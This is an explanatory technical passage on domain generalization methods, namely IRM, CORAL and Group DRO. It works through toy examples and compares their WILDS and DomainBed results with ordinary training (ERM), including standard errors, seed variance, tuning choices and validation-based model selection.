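IRM allows the features to differ between domains, provided that the same classifier is the best one for them in every domain. Checking this directly would mean finding the best classifier for each domain at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version, IRMv1, which multiplies the model's output by a dummy scale $s$. This scale always stays at 1, but IRMv1 calculates how each domain's loss would change if it moved. The penalty is the average of the squared gradients:

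$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_d\left(\frac{\partial L_d(s\cdot\text{output})}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s=1}\right)^2$$

A negative gradient means that larger outputs would lower the loss in that domain, and a positive one means that smaller outputs would. If the gradient is zero in every domain, rescaling the output would not lower the loss in any of them. In classification, rescaling makes the model more or less confident, so the penalty is high when the model is underconfident in one domain and overconfident in another.

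To see how this works, take a feature $z$ that is either $-1$ or $1$, and a label $y$ that is also $-1$ or $1$. They agree in 90% of the examples from domain A and 70% of those from domain B. The average of $zy$, which measures how strongly the feature predicts the label, is then 0.8 in A and 0.4 in B. The model predicts $cz$ for some weight $c$, and the loss is the squared error, as it is in PovertyMap. With the dummy scale, the loss in a domain where the average of $zy$ is $a_d$ is

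$$L_d(s)=s^2c^2-2sc\,a_d+1$$

and its gradient at $s=1$ is $2c(c-a_d)$.

With equal amounts of data from each domain, ERM gives $c=0.6$, halfway between the best weights for A (0.8) and B (0.4). The gradient is $2\times0.6\times(0.6-0.8)=-0.24$ in A and $+0.24$ in B, so the average squared gradient is 0.0576. At $\lambda=1$, the penalty lowers the best weight only from 0.6 to about 0.56. At $\lambda=100$, the best weight falls to about 0.004, and the model practically stops using the feature. No weight between 0.4 and 0.8 would bring the penalty to zero, because each domain has a different best weight. If the feature and the label had agreed equally often in both domains, the penalty would have been zero at the ERM weight.

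IRMv1's dummy scale can detect only some disagreements between domains. Suppose two independent features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their best weights are 0.8 and 0.4 in domain A, and 0.4 and 0.8 in domain B. A model that gives both features a weight of 0.6 has a gradient of $2\times(0.72-0.72)=0$ with respect to the scale in each domain, so its penalty is zero, even though different weights would reduce the error in each domain. The penalty is zero because it depends only on how the error changes when the whole output is made larger or smaller, not when the mix of features changes.

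The gradient must be estimated from a few examples, and squaring a noisy estimate would make the penalty too large on average. The usual code avoids this by splitting each domain's examples in half and multiplying the gradients computed from each half. This works if the halves are independent samples, but Koh and colleagues suspect the result is biased in small domains.

### Concentrating on the worst domain: Group DRO

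Group DRO gives each training domain a weight $q_d$, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimises the weighted loss $\sum_d q_dL_d$. Before updating the model, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that domain's loss, and rescales the weights so that they still add up to 1:

$$q_d\leftarrow\frac{q_d\,e^{\eta L_d}}{\sum_{e}q_e\,e^{\eta L_e}}$$

The method shifts weight towards the domains where the model does badly, which in the long run approximates minimising the loss of the worst domain. The step size $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights move, and Koh and colleagues left it at the default of 0.01.

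In the example with one feature, ERM's choice of $c=0.6$ gives a loss of 0.40 in domain A and 0.88 in domain B. Starting from equal weights, one step of Group DRO raises B's weight only from 50% to 50.1%. But the changes compound, and if the gap in losses stayed the same, B's weight would exceed 99% after 1,000 steps. As B's weight rises, the best value of $c$ moves towards 0.4, where the loss is 0.52 in A and 0.84 in B. Group DRO therefore keeps using the feature, with the value of $c$ that suits the worst domain, whereas IRMv1 with a large penalty discards it.

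Group DRO makes no allowance for a domain that is simply harder. If B's labels were wrong more often, its loss would stay high whatever the model did, and its weight would keep rising. The method also needs training losses to stay above zero, because when a network fits every training example perfectly, no domain is worst and changing the weights has no effect. Koh and colleagues relied on early stopping to prevent this.

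### What each method assumes

Alignment methods assume that a good model's features have the same distribution in every domain, while IRM assumes that they have the same relation to the label in every domain. A representation can meet one of these conditions and violate the other.

In the example above, suppose that $z$ is $-1$ or $1$ equally often in both domains. The features then have identical distributions, so CORAL and DANN have nothing to correct, even though $z$ predicts the label much better in A than in B.

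Now suppose instead that $z$ and $y$ are related in the same way everywhere: whatever the value of $z$, the label matches it 90% of the time. But $z$ is 1 in 80% of A's examples and only 20% of B's. For instance, $z$ might indicate whether a photo seems to contain an impala, and impalas might be common at one camera and rare at the other. The same classifier is best for both cameras, so IRM's condition holds. The features, however, have a mean of 0.6 in A and $-0.6$ in B, which gives a CORAL penalty of $1.2^2=1.44$, and DANN's discriminator could guess the camera correctly 80% of the time. Both methods would push the featurizer to suppress a perfectly reliable signal. (This is a case of label shift, since the label is 1 in 74% of A's examples and 26% of B's.)

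| Example | CORAL penalty | IRMv1 penalty | Losses in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, different relation to the label | 0 | 0.058 | 0.40 and 0.88 |
| Different features, same relation to the label | 1.44 | 0 | 0.36 and 0.36 |

The values in the table are for the weight ERM would choose. Group DRO requires neither condition and responds only to the losses in the last column, so it would change the domain weights in the first case and leave them unchanged in the second. It limits the loss for any mixture of the training domains, but a new hospital is not such a mixture. Using Group DRO for domain generalization therefore depends on the hope that a model that does fairly well at every training hospital will also do well elsewhere.

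Which assumption seems plausible depends on the dataset. In Camelyon17, matching the features is a sensible aim because dyes change the look of the tissue and the classes are balanced at every hospital. If metal roofs indicated wealth in one country and poverty in another, a hypothetical case, that would be closer to what IRM is meant to detect. On Amazon, if two users would write the same review but give it different ratings, IRM could satisfy its condition only by discarding the parts of the text that they rate differently.

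### How WILDS forms the domains and minibatches

Meerkat, a software library that contains a copy of WILDS's default settings, lists the field that the methods treat as the domain in each dataset and the make-up of the minibatches. Dividing the batch size by the number of domains gives the examples per domain:

| Dataset | Field used as the domain | Training domains | Domains per minibatch | Examples per domain |
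|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| iWildCam | camera | 243 | 2 | 8 |
| FMoW | year | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| PovertyMap | country | 13–14 | 8 | 8 |
| Amazon | user | 1,252 | 2 | 4 |

On FMoW, the methods compare years, while the benchmark's score is accuracy in the worst region. Group DRO therefore gives more weight to the hardest year, but its objective does not single out Africa. On PovertyMap, the methods compare countries, while the score is the lower of the urban and rural correlations. On either dataset, a method could equalize its features or losses across all the training domains without reducing the disparity that the benchmark measures.

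CivilComments needed a different approach because one comment can mention several identities, so its groups overlap. The researchers first found that, among non-toxic comments, their model was least accurate on those mentioning Black people. They then divided the data into four groups by whether a comment mentioned Black people and whether it was toxic.

CORAL and IRM need several examples from a domain to estimate its features or its gradient, but a minibatch can't hold several examples from each of 243 cameras. The WILDS software therefore picks a few domains at random and then samples from each. The default is 8 examples per domain, though Camelyon17 and Amazon use different numbers. Koh and colleagues kept the total batch size the same as for ERM, so more domains would have meant fewer examples from each.

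As a result, the methods make only a few comparisons at a time. On Camelyon17, each step of CORAL compares one pair of hospitals out of three possible pairs. Amazon's 1,252 training users form 783,126 pairs, but three passes through the data in minibatches of eight reviews take only about 92,000 steps, each comparing one pair. CORAL therefore never directly compares most pairs of users. It relies on matching some pairs to bring others closer too, which may happen because all users share a featurizer.

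The comparisons are also noisy, because two samples of 8 examples have different means even if they come from the same distribution. For a feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference between the two means is $2\sigma^2/8$, or a quarter of the variance. With Amazon's 4 examples per user, it is half. CORAL's penalty is therefore above zero even for identical domains, and the featurizer can lower it by making the features vary less. Larger minibatches would reduce this noise but wouldn't necessarily produce better models. For IRM, *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* reports that small-batch training did better than a set of large-batch optimisation techniques.

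Group DRO doesn't need a group of examples from each domain in the minibatch. For this method, the software draws each example separately by choosing a domain at random and then an example from it. Each iWildCam camera therefore contributes a photo about once every 15 minibatches on average.

By default, the software selects each domain with equal probability, however many examples it has. WILDS's *get started* guide notes that this gives small domains more weight, and that users can turn it off. The effect is large on iWildCam because some cameras have far more photos than others. Under ERM, each photo counts equally, so a camera with 1,000 photos has 100 times the influence of a camera with 10, whereas uniform sampling gives both cameras the same influence. The training cameras average 534 photos each, so uniform sampling selects a photo from the 10-photo camera about 53 times as often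 as ERM would, and a photo from the 1,000-photo camera about half as often. It also changes the mix of species, because animals that appear mainly at cameras with few photos become more common in training.

On Amazon the effect is milder, because training users have 196 reviews on average and none has fewer than 75. A review by one of the least active users therefore counts at most 2.6 times as much as it would under ERM.

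Sampling domains uniformly changes the training objective of CORAL and IRM even without a penalty. With $N$ training examples in $D$ domains, and $n_d$ examples in domain $d$, ERM gives each example a weight of $1/N$, while uniform sampling gives it $1/(Dn_d)$. With $\lambda$ set to zero, CORAL and IRM would therefore minimise the simple average of the domains' losses, which is the same as ERM's objective only if all the domains are the same size. Any difference in score between CORAL and ERM combines the effects of the penalty and this reweighting. Uniform sampling leaves Group DRO's objective unchanged, since the method still minimises the loss of the worst domain, but Koh and colleagues say it makes the optimisation more stable.

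## How did the methods score against ordinary training?

In a 2021 paper, Koh and colleagues compared CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, the benchmark's original baselines, with ordinary training (ERM) on the WILDS datasets. Researchers have since tried many other methods. On each dataset, Koh and colleagues used the same type of network for every method. They chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM.

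The table gives scores on new domains, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviations are over ten training runs for Camelyon17 and three for iWildCam, FMoW and Amazon. For PovertyMap, they are over the five divisions of the countries, and are large partly because some countries are harder than others.

| Dataset | Metric | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy (%) | 70.3 (6.4) | 59.5 (7.7) | 68.4 (7.3) | 64.2 (8.1) |
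| iWildCam | macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.8 (0.1) | 23.9 (2.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| FMoW | accuracy in the worst region (%) | 32.3 (1.3) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.8 (0.8) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
| Amazon | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile (%) | 53.8 (0.8) | 52.9 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.4 (0.8) |

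Of the 15 scores for the three methods, only CORAL's on iWildCam is higher than ERM's.

### Hospitals

Camelyon17 seemed a promising dataset for matching features, but CORAL did worst there, with 59.5% accuracy on a task where guessing gets 50%. Its results at the other hospitals were much better:

| Method | Training hospitals, new patches | Fourth hospital (validation) | Fifth hospital (test) |
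|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% | 84.9% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 95.4% | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 91.6% | 86.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.5% | 68.4% |

CORAL had the highest average accuracy at the training hospitals and tied with IRM for the highest at the fourth hospital, which, like the fifth, was new to the models. The penalty evidently hadn't stopped the network from learning to recognise tumours. But CORAL's accuracy fell by 26.7 points from the fourth hospital to the fifth, compared with 14.6 for ERM. The penalty may have made the features of the three training hospitals more alike in a way that also suited the fourth hospital but not the fifth, whose slides look the most unusual.

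All three alternatives did slightly better than ERM at the fourth hospital but worse at the fifth, so anyone using the fourth to choose a method would also have been misled. The differences at the fourth hospital are small, though, and accuracy at the fifth varies so much between training runs that the exact ranking is uncertain.

### Camera traps

On iWildCam, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points of macro F1 at new cameras. At familiar cameras, it scored 43.5, which is 3.5 points below ERM. The gap between familiar and new cameras was 16.0 points for ERM and 10.7 for CORAL, but about two-thirds of that difference came from CORAL's lower score at familiar cameras. On the 32 validation cameras, which were also absent from the training data, CORAL scored 37.0 and ERM scored 37.4, so the evidence that CORAL helps at new cameras is weak.

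IRM scored 22.4 at the cameras it had trained on, less than half of ERM's 47.0, so its low score at new cameras comes mostly from failing to learn the task. The suspected bias in IRM's penalty for small domains may be the cause, but Koh and colleagues didn't confirm this.

Group DRO was slightly more accurate than ERM at new cameras (72.7% against 71.6%), but its macro F1 was 7 points lower. It therefore probably fell furthest behind ERM on the rarer animals.

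### Regions, countries and users

On FMoW, all three methods had lower average accuracy than ERM on the earlier images as well as the later ones:

| Method | All regions, before 2013 | All regions, 2016–2017 | Africa, before 2013 | Africa, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.7% | 53.0% | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| CORAL | 57.2% | 50.5% | 69.2% | 31.7% |
| IRM | 57.7% | 50.8% | 69.7% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | 59.4% | 52.1% | 69.2% | 30.8% |

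CORAL scored 2.5 points below ERM in both periods, so its drop over time was the same 6.7 points. In Africa, all four methods fell from about 69% to 30–32%. Comparing years during training did not prevent this drop, the largest in the dataset.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers a hypothesis that could explain the fall in average accuracy. Minimising the ordinary loss and a penalty together may leave the ordinary loss higher than ordinary training would, and the model then does worse on both familiar and new domains. On FMoW, however, the penalty may not be the only cause, because the CORAL and IRM models were also trained with all years sampled equally.

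The PovertyMap results don't fit that hypothesis as well. In familiar countries, CORAL scored 0.59, slightly above ERM's 0.57, and IRM equalled ERM. In new countries, CORAL and IRM scored slightly below ERM. Group DRO scored lowest, with 0.54 in familiar countries and 0.39 in new ones.

On Amazon, the methods differ very little at the 10th percentile of user accuracy. With 75 test reviews per user, one review changes a user's accuracy by 1.3 points. ERM leads CORAL and Group DRO by less than that, and IRM by about that much. The methods differ more in average accuracy on new users, with ERM at 71.9%, CORAL at 71.1%, IRM at 70.5% and Group DRO at 70.0%. Group DRO narrowed the gap between the average and the 10th percentile from 18.1 points to 16.7, but only because its average fell. Its accuracy at the 10th percentile was no higher than ERM's.

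### The other five datasets

| Dataset | Metric | ERM | CORAL | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | average accuracy (%) | 29.9 (0.4) | 28.4 (0.3) | 23.0 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | average precision (%) | 27.2 (0.3) | 17.9 (0.5) | 22.4 (0.6) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat | average accuracy (%) | 51.2 (1.8) | not run | 47.9 (2.0) | not run |
| Py150 | accuracy on class and method names (%) | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |
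| CivilComments | accuracy in the worst group (%) | 56.0 (3.6) | 65.6 (1.3) | 70.0 (2.0) | 66.3 (2.1) |

(ERM's GlobalWheat score is for the full test set. The 49.6% in the mixed-to-test comparison was for half of it. Koh and colleagues left out CORAL and IRM because neither adapts easily to drawing boxes around objects.)

The clearest case of a method failing to learn its training data is on OGB-MolPCBA, the molecule dataset. On the training molecules, ERM's average precision was 36.1%, CORAL's was 20.0% and IRM's was 15.9%. CORAL did worse on molecules it had trained on than ERM did on new ones. Larger penalties made the problem worse. The domains average fewer than eight training molecules each, which gives CORAL and IRM little to compare.

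In RxRx1, the collection of cell images, each experimental batch is a domain and contains only one of four types of human cell. Two batches can therefore differ because laboratory conditions varied or because they contain different types of cell, and a method that treats all batches alike can't separate these two causes.

On Py150, the code-completion dataset, the penalties narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and new repositories, from 7.5 points for ERM to 4.7 for CORAL and 3.0 for IRM. But IRM, which had the smallest gap, was less accurate than ERM on both kinds of repository, by 8.1 points on familiar ones and 3.6 points on new ones.

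Koh and colleagues compared ERM with CORAL nine times, with IRM nine times and with Group DRO ten times. The other method scored higher than ERM in four of these 28 comparisons, three of them on CivilComments, the only dataset where every test domain also appears in training. On the nine datasets with new test domains, only CORAL on iWildCam beat ERM. That is one win in 25 comparisons, or one in 16 without Group DRO.

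ERM scored higher in the other 24. In seven of these, all on Camelyon17, FMoW, PovertyMap or Amazon, its lead was no larger than its own standard deviation. Those seven are closer to ties than to wins for ERM.

Koh and colleagues were still optimistic about future methods, partly because the existing ones came from other settings. CORAL is meant for cases where unlabelled data from the test domain is available, and Group DRO for subpopulation shift. That reason doesn't apply to IRM, which was meant for domain generalization. IRM had the lowest score on six of the nine datasets where the researchers ran every method.

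### Why CivilComments is different

A model's score on CivilComments is its lowest accuracy across 16 groups of test comments, with one toxic and one non-toxic group for each of eight demographic identities that a comment might mention. ERM classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but only 56.0% in its worst group.

Most comments are not toxic, so a model can reach a low average loss while missing many of the toxic ones. ERM recognised only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mentioned religions other than Christianity and Islam, for example. A simple remedy is to resample the training data so that the model sees rare kinds of comment more often. Koh and colleagues tried this alone and in combination with the other methods:

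| Training method | Groups sampled equally | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Resampling alone | toxic, non-toxic | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | toxic, non-toxic | 90.2% | 69.1% |
| Resampling alone | toxic or not × mentions Black people or not | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| CORAL | same four groups | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| IRM | same four groups | 88.8% | 66.3% |
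| Group DRO | same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% |

CORAL and IRM score about 10 points higher than ERM, but resampling the same four groups without any penalty does just as well. Adding the penalty lowers the score by 0.6 points for CORAL and raises it by 0.1 for IRM. Koh and colleagues therefore attribute the gains to resampling, which their implementations of CORAL and IRM do automatically.

Group DRO's gain is harder to attribute. It scored 70.0%, 3.8 points higher than resampling the same four groups, so adjusting the weights during training may have helped. But resampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally, which uses no information about identities, scored only 0.8 points lower than Group DRO, so almost all of Group DRO's 14-point improvement over ERM was possible without the domain metadata.

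More detailed metadata didn't help much either. Group DRO with the four groups did slightly better on comments mentioning Black people, but worse on some others, such as non-toxic comments mentioning LGBTQ people. Using 512 groups, one for every combination of toxicity and the eight identities, gave similar results.

Resampling can work on CivilComments because the training data includes labelled examples from every group in the test. The model does badly on some groups because they contribute little to the average loss. Giving them more weight corrects this but lowers average accuracy by 2 or 3 points. Resampling can't do the same for a new hospital or camera, because the training data has no examples from it.

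### DomainBed

Earlier tests on other image datasets had given a similar result. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, software that runs many domain generalization methods under the same conditions. Two of its seven image datasets consist of handwritten digits with artificial colours or rotations, and the others include camera trap photos and mixtures of photographs and drawings. They held out one domain at a time for testing and trained on the rest. For every method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the whole study three times.

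They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. The first uses held-back data from the training domains, and the second leaves out each training domain in turn. The third uses data from the test domain, which would be cheating in a real comparison but gives an idea of how much better the choice could be. In the first version of the study, from 2020, the average accuracies over the seven datasets were:

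| Method | Chosen on training domains | Chosen by leaving out a training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

IRM has the largest lead over ERM in the table, 0.3 points in the last column, and that lead comes entirely from the coloured digits. IRM reached 70.2% on that dataset and ERM 58.5%, but IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM on the other six datasets. Even on the coloured digits, IRM lost its advantage when the researchers chose the settings using the training domains (51.8% for IRM and 52.0% for ERM).

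The 2021 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* covered 14 methods and 58,000 trained networks. It reports that no method's average was more than one point above ERM's, and that none of the gains was statistically significant. CORAL had the highest average, and the researchers advised using either CORAL or ERM.

The methods' scores were closer together in DomainBed than in WILDS, where some methods fell far behind. On DomainBed's camera-trap photos, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM 47.2%, whereas IRM was far behind ERM on iWildCam. One likely reason is that DomainBed tuned every setting separately for each method. Most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight near zero, so thorough tuning should keep them from scoring much lower than ERM. The smallest penalty weight that WILDS tried for IRM was 1.

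Earlier papers often reported clear gains over ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their own ERM models averaged 81.9% on four of the datasets, while the best published result for each dataset averaged 81.6%. They attribute this partly to using a larger network than some of the earlier studies, and note that the competing methods might also improve with a stronger implementation. *ERM++* (2023) later reported a gain of over 5% on five datasets from changes to ordinary training, such as making better use of the training data.

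## How far can these comparisons be trusted?

Most of ERM's leads over CORAL, IRM and Group DRO are small, and scores vary between training runs, so retraining the models could change the ranking. Koh and colleagues also chose most of the training settings to suit ERM, which may have given it an advantage. The ranking could also depend on which data they used to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep, since this choice affects every score.

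### Standard errors

The main results come with standard deviations, which measure how much individual training runs differ from one another. To compare two averages, we need the standard error, which gets smaller as the number of runs grows. If methods A and B have standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ over $n$ runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{n}}$$

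On Camelyon17, the standard deviations over ten runs are 6.4 points for ERM and 7.7 for CORAL, so the standard error of the difference between their means is 3.2 points. ERM's lead of 10.8 points is 3.4 standard errors. The table gives ERM's lead over each method on four datasets, with the number of standard errors in brackets. A negative number means the other method was ahead.

| Dataset | Runs per method | CORAL | Group DRO | IRM |
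|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10.8 (3.4) | 1.9 (0.6) | 6.1 (1.9) |
| iWildCam | 3 | −1.8 (−2.4) | 7.1 (5.0) | 15.9 (5.4) |
| FMoW | 3 | 0.6 (0.6) | 1.5 (1.7) | 2.3 (2.1) |
| Amazon | 3 | 0.9 (1.4) | 0.5 (1.1) | 1.4 (2.1) |

With ten runs per method, a difference of more than about 2.1 standard errors would occur less than 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good. With three runs, the threshold is at least 2.8, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. By this standard, ERM clearly beat CORAL on Camelyon17 and both Group DRO and IRM on iWildCam. The other nine differences could be due to chance, although eight of them also favour ERM.

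CORAL's lead on iWildCam is one of those nine. The lead is 2.4 standard errors, but the threshold here is about 4.3 because nearly all the measured noise comes from ERM's three runs. CORAL's standard deviation of only 0.1 on the test cameras was probably luck, since the same three CORAL runs had standard deviations of 1.2 on the validation cameras and 3.5 on familiar cameras. If CORAL's runs vary as much as ERM's, its lead is only 1.7 standard errors.

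Each user has 75 test reviews, so the Amazon scores can take only certain values. Group DRO scored 53.3% in all three runs, or 40 correct reviews out of 75. ERM's average and standard deviation match two runs with 40 correct and one with 41, and CORAL's match two with 40 and one with 39. The difference between ERM and CORAL would then be two reviews over three runs.

PovertyMap needs a different calculation because its standard deviations are taken across five splits of the countries, with one training run per split. Every method uses the same splits, so the fair comparison is between two methods' scores on each split. Koh and colleagues warn that the published standard deviations can make the methods look noisier than they are.

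ERM's lead of 0.06 over Group DRO would be 1.6 standard errors if their scores were independent. But if both methods scored poorly on the same countries, and their scores had a correlation of 0.9 across the divisions, the lead would be 5 standard errors. ERM's lead of 0.01 over CORAL would be less than one standard error in either case.

None of these calculations account for the choice of test domains. The ten runs on Camelyon17 give good evidence that CORAL, with these settings, does worse than ERM at the fifth hospital, but we can't infer from them how it would do at a sixth hospital.

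### Why identical settings give different results on Camelyon17

The ten ERM runs on Camelyon17 used the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the order of the minibatches. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) list each network's accuracy at the fifth hospital after retraining only the final layer, which barely changed the results. In ascending order, the scores are 60.2, 60.4, 64.4, 68.4, 71.9, 73.3, 74.2, 78.0, 78.3 and 78.5%.

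The average accuracy of just three of these networks could have fallen anywhere between 61.7% and 78.3%, a wider range than ERM's lead over CORAL. The WILDS leaderboard therefore requires ten runs on Camelyon17 but only three on most other datasets.

Results varied much less between runs at the fourth hospital. CORAL's standard deviation was 1.4 points there and 7.7 at the fifth hospital, and IRM's was 1.4 and 8.1. This is partly because early stopping used the fourth hospital's data, which evens out the differences there. Koh and colleagues conclude that some settings and seeds give good models for both familiar and new hospitals, but that researchers can't reliably identify them from the training and validation data.

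This problem is known as *underspecification*. Many different models fit the training data equally well, and the data don't determine which one training will produce. For instance, a network might recognise tumours by the shape, spacing or colour of the cells. All three might work at the training hospitals, but colour could fail at a hospital that uses a different dye. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also reports a wide scatter on this dataset, even after averaging ten runs of each model.

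Teney and colleagues tested how many different models the same features could support. They took one of the ten networks, kept its 1,024 features fixed, and trained only a new linear classifier on top. With ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy at the fifth hospital was close to 68.4% whatever the seed.

They then trained 12 classifiers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two classifiers' weights, so it is zero when the weights are at right angles. They also limited the weights to directions in which real images vary. Otherwise, two classifiers could have very different weights and still make the same predictions on every slide.

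The best of the 12 classifiers reached 81.6% at the fifth hospital, averaged over six repetitions. Fine-tuning and combining the classifiers raised this to 82.5%. The network had therefore learned features useful at the new hospital, but ordinary training of the final layer had used them poorly. The researchers picked the best classifier using labels from the fifth hospital, so these results show what perfect selection could achieve and aren't comparable with the WILDS scores.

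Without those labels, it was difficult to choose the best classifier. A classifier's accuracy on familiar hospitals did not correlate with its accuracy at either new hospital, and the best classifier for the fourth hospital was typically not the best for the fifth. Labelling 1% of the fifth hospital's patches solved the problem. In a few repeated experiments, accuracy on that sample had a correlation of more than 0.99 with accuracy on the test set. However, the sample came from the same ten slides as the rest of the test set, so a sample of the same size might predict accuracy on new patients less well.

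The results still depended heavily on the choice of network. When Teney and colleagues repeated the full procedure with all ten networks, the gain over ordinary training ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 points, and final accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%.

### Settings chosen for ERM

Koh and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for ERM on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, and four learning rates on Amazon. For the other methods, they tuned only the penalty weight, trying 0.1, 1 and 10 for CORAL and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for IRM.

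On Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap, the best weight in this search was the smallest available for both IRM and CORAL. On Amazon, it was the smallest for IRM and the middle one for CORAL. When the best value is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it.

This could mean the researchers tuned the methods too little. A CORAL weight of 0.01 might have worked better than 0.1, and a learning rate that suits ERM may not suit a loss with an extra penalty. Some later work has used weaker penalties. *Chaos Is a LADDER*, for example, set IRM's weight to 0.1 on FMoW and iWildCam, a tenth of the smallest value in the WILDS search.

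A poor choice of weight decay can also lower a method's average accuracy and make its results noisier. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) tested vREx, a method that penalises differences in loss between domains, on Camelyon17, starting from weights that already captured a wide variety of features. With a weight decay of 0.0001, vREx reached 79.7% accuracy at the fifth hospital, with a spread of 1.7 points between runs. With 0.01, the value that WILDS had chosen for ERM, it reached 75.8%, with a spread of 7.3 points. Because the method and starting weights were different, these results don't show how much accuracy CORAL or IRM lost by reusing ERM's setting.

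The other interpretation is that the penalty did not help. If the smallest weight gives the best validation score, the best weight may be zero, which would leave ordinary training with all domains sampled equally.

The validation scores help to distinguish these possibilities. The table shows how far each method was above or below ERM on the OOD validation set and on the test set, using each dataset's official metric:

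| Dataset | CORAL, validation | CORAL, test | IRM, validation | IRM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | +1.3 | −10.8 | +1.3 | −6.1 |
| iWildCam | −0.4 | +1.8 | −17.2 | −15.9 |
| FMoW | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| PovertyMap | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Amazon | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

On iWildCam, FMoW and Amazon, both methods scored below ERM on the validation set, so more tuning could have helped. A search that included a penalty weight of zero and ERM's way of sampling would at least have matched ERM's validation score. IRM's result on iWildCam is the most doubtful, given the suspected bias in its penalty.

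On Camelyon17 and PovertyMap, both methods led on the validation set but not on the test set, so raising their validation scores further wouldn't necessarily have improved their test scores. In five of the table's ten comparisons, the method that scored higher on the validation set did worse on the test set, though several of the differences are too small to mean much.

### Choosing a model on familiar or new domains

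Koh and colleagues also checked how ERM would have scored if they had chosen its settings and stopping time using ID validation data, from the training domains, instead of the OOD validation set. These are the scores on the test domains, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Dataset | Chosen on ID validation data | Chosen on OOD validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 65.8% (4.9) | 70.3% (6.4) |
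| iWildCam | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| FMoW | 31.9% (0.8) | 32.8% (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8% (0.8) | 53.8% (0.8) |

(The FMoW and PovertyMap scores in the last column differ slightly from those in the main results.)

Selecting models on OOD validation data did at least as well as selecting on ID data on every dataset, but only the gain on Camelyon17 is large, and it is only 1.8 standard errors. OOD selection also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%. The gap between training and new hospitals is therefore 32.9 points with ID selection and 22.9 with OOD selection.

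ID validation data is especially uninformative on Camelyon17 because the validation patches overlap with the training patches. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reran the ERM recipe with up to ten passes through the training data instead of five, and used ID data to choose the model. Accuracy was 96.6% on the ID validation patches, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two new hospitals.

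On some datasets, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy can mean passing over models with higher OOD accuracy. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) retrained linear classifiers on fixed Camelyon17 features, as Teney and colleagues had done, and found that some classifiers with higher OOD accuracy had lower ID accuracy. It found similar trade-offs, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

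DomainBed gave the opposite result. ERM's average accuracy was about 3 points higher when validation used held-back data from the training domains than when it used whole domains left out of training. Koh and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because most WILDS datasets have many more domains than DomainBed's, whose domains can also be very unlike each other. A model's accuracy on cartoons may not predict its accuracy on photos well, whereas one group of camera traps is more likely to resemble another. WILDS also has separate validation domains, while DomainBed had to take them from the training set.

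Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether combining the two approaches would work better. Zaveri trained image classifiers with 64 settings and kept the 16 that did best on held-back data from the training domains. The next step was to leave out each training domain in turn and choose the setting with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across those domains, which favours consistent models. Zaveri developed this rule on two datasets and fixed it before testing it on two others, one of camera trap photos and one of car interiors.

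The rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points compared with using held-back data from the training domains (95% interval −0.7 to +1.0). It did better on five of the 14 test domains and worse on nine, with effects ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 for one car model. The interval is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm. The two test datasets had only four and ten domains, so the result may not apply to WILDS datasets with hundreds.

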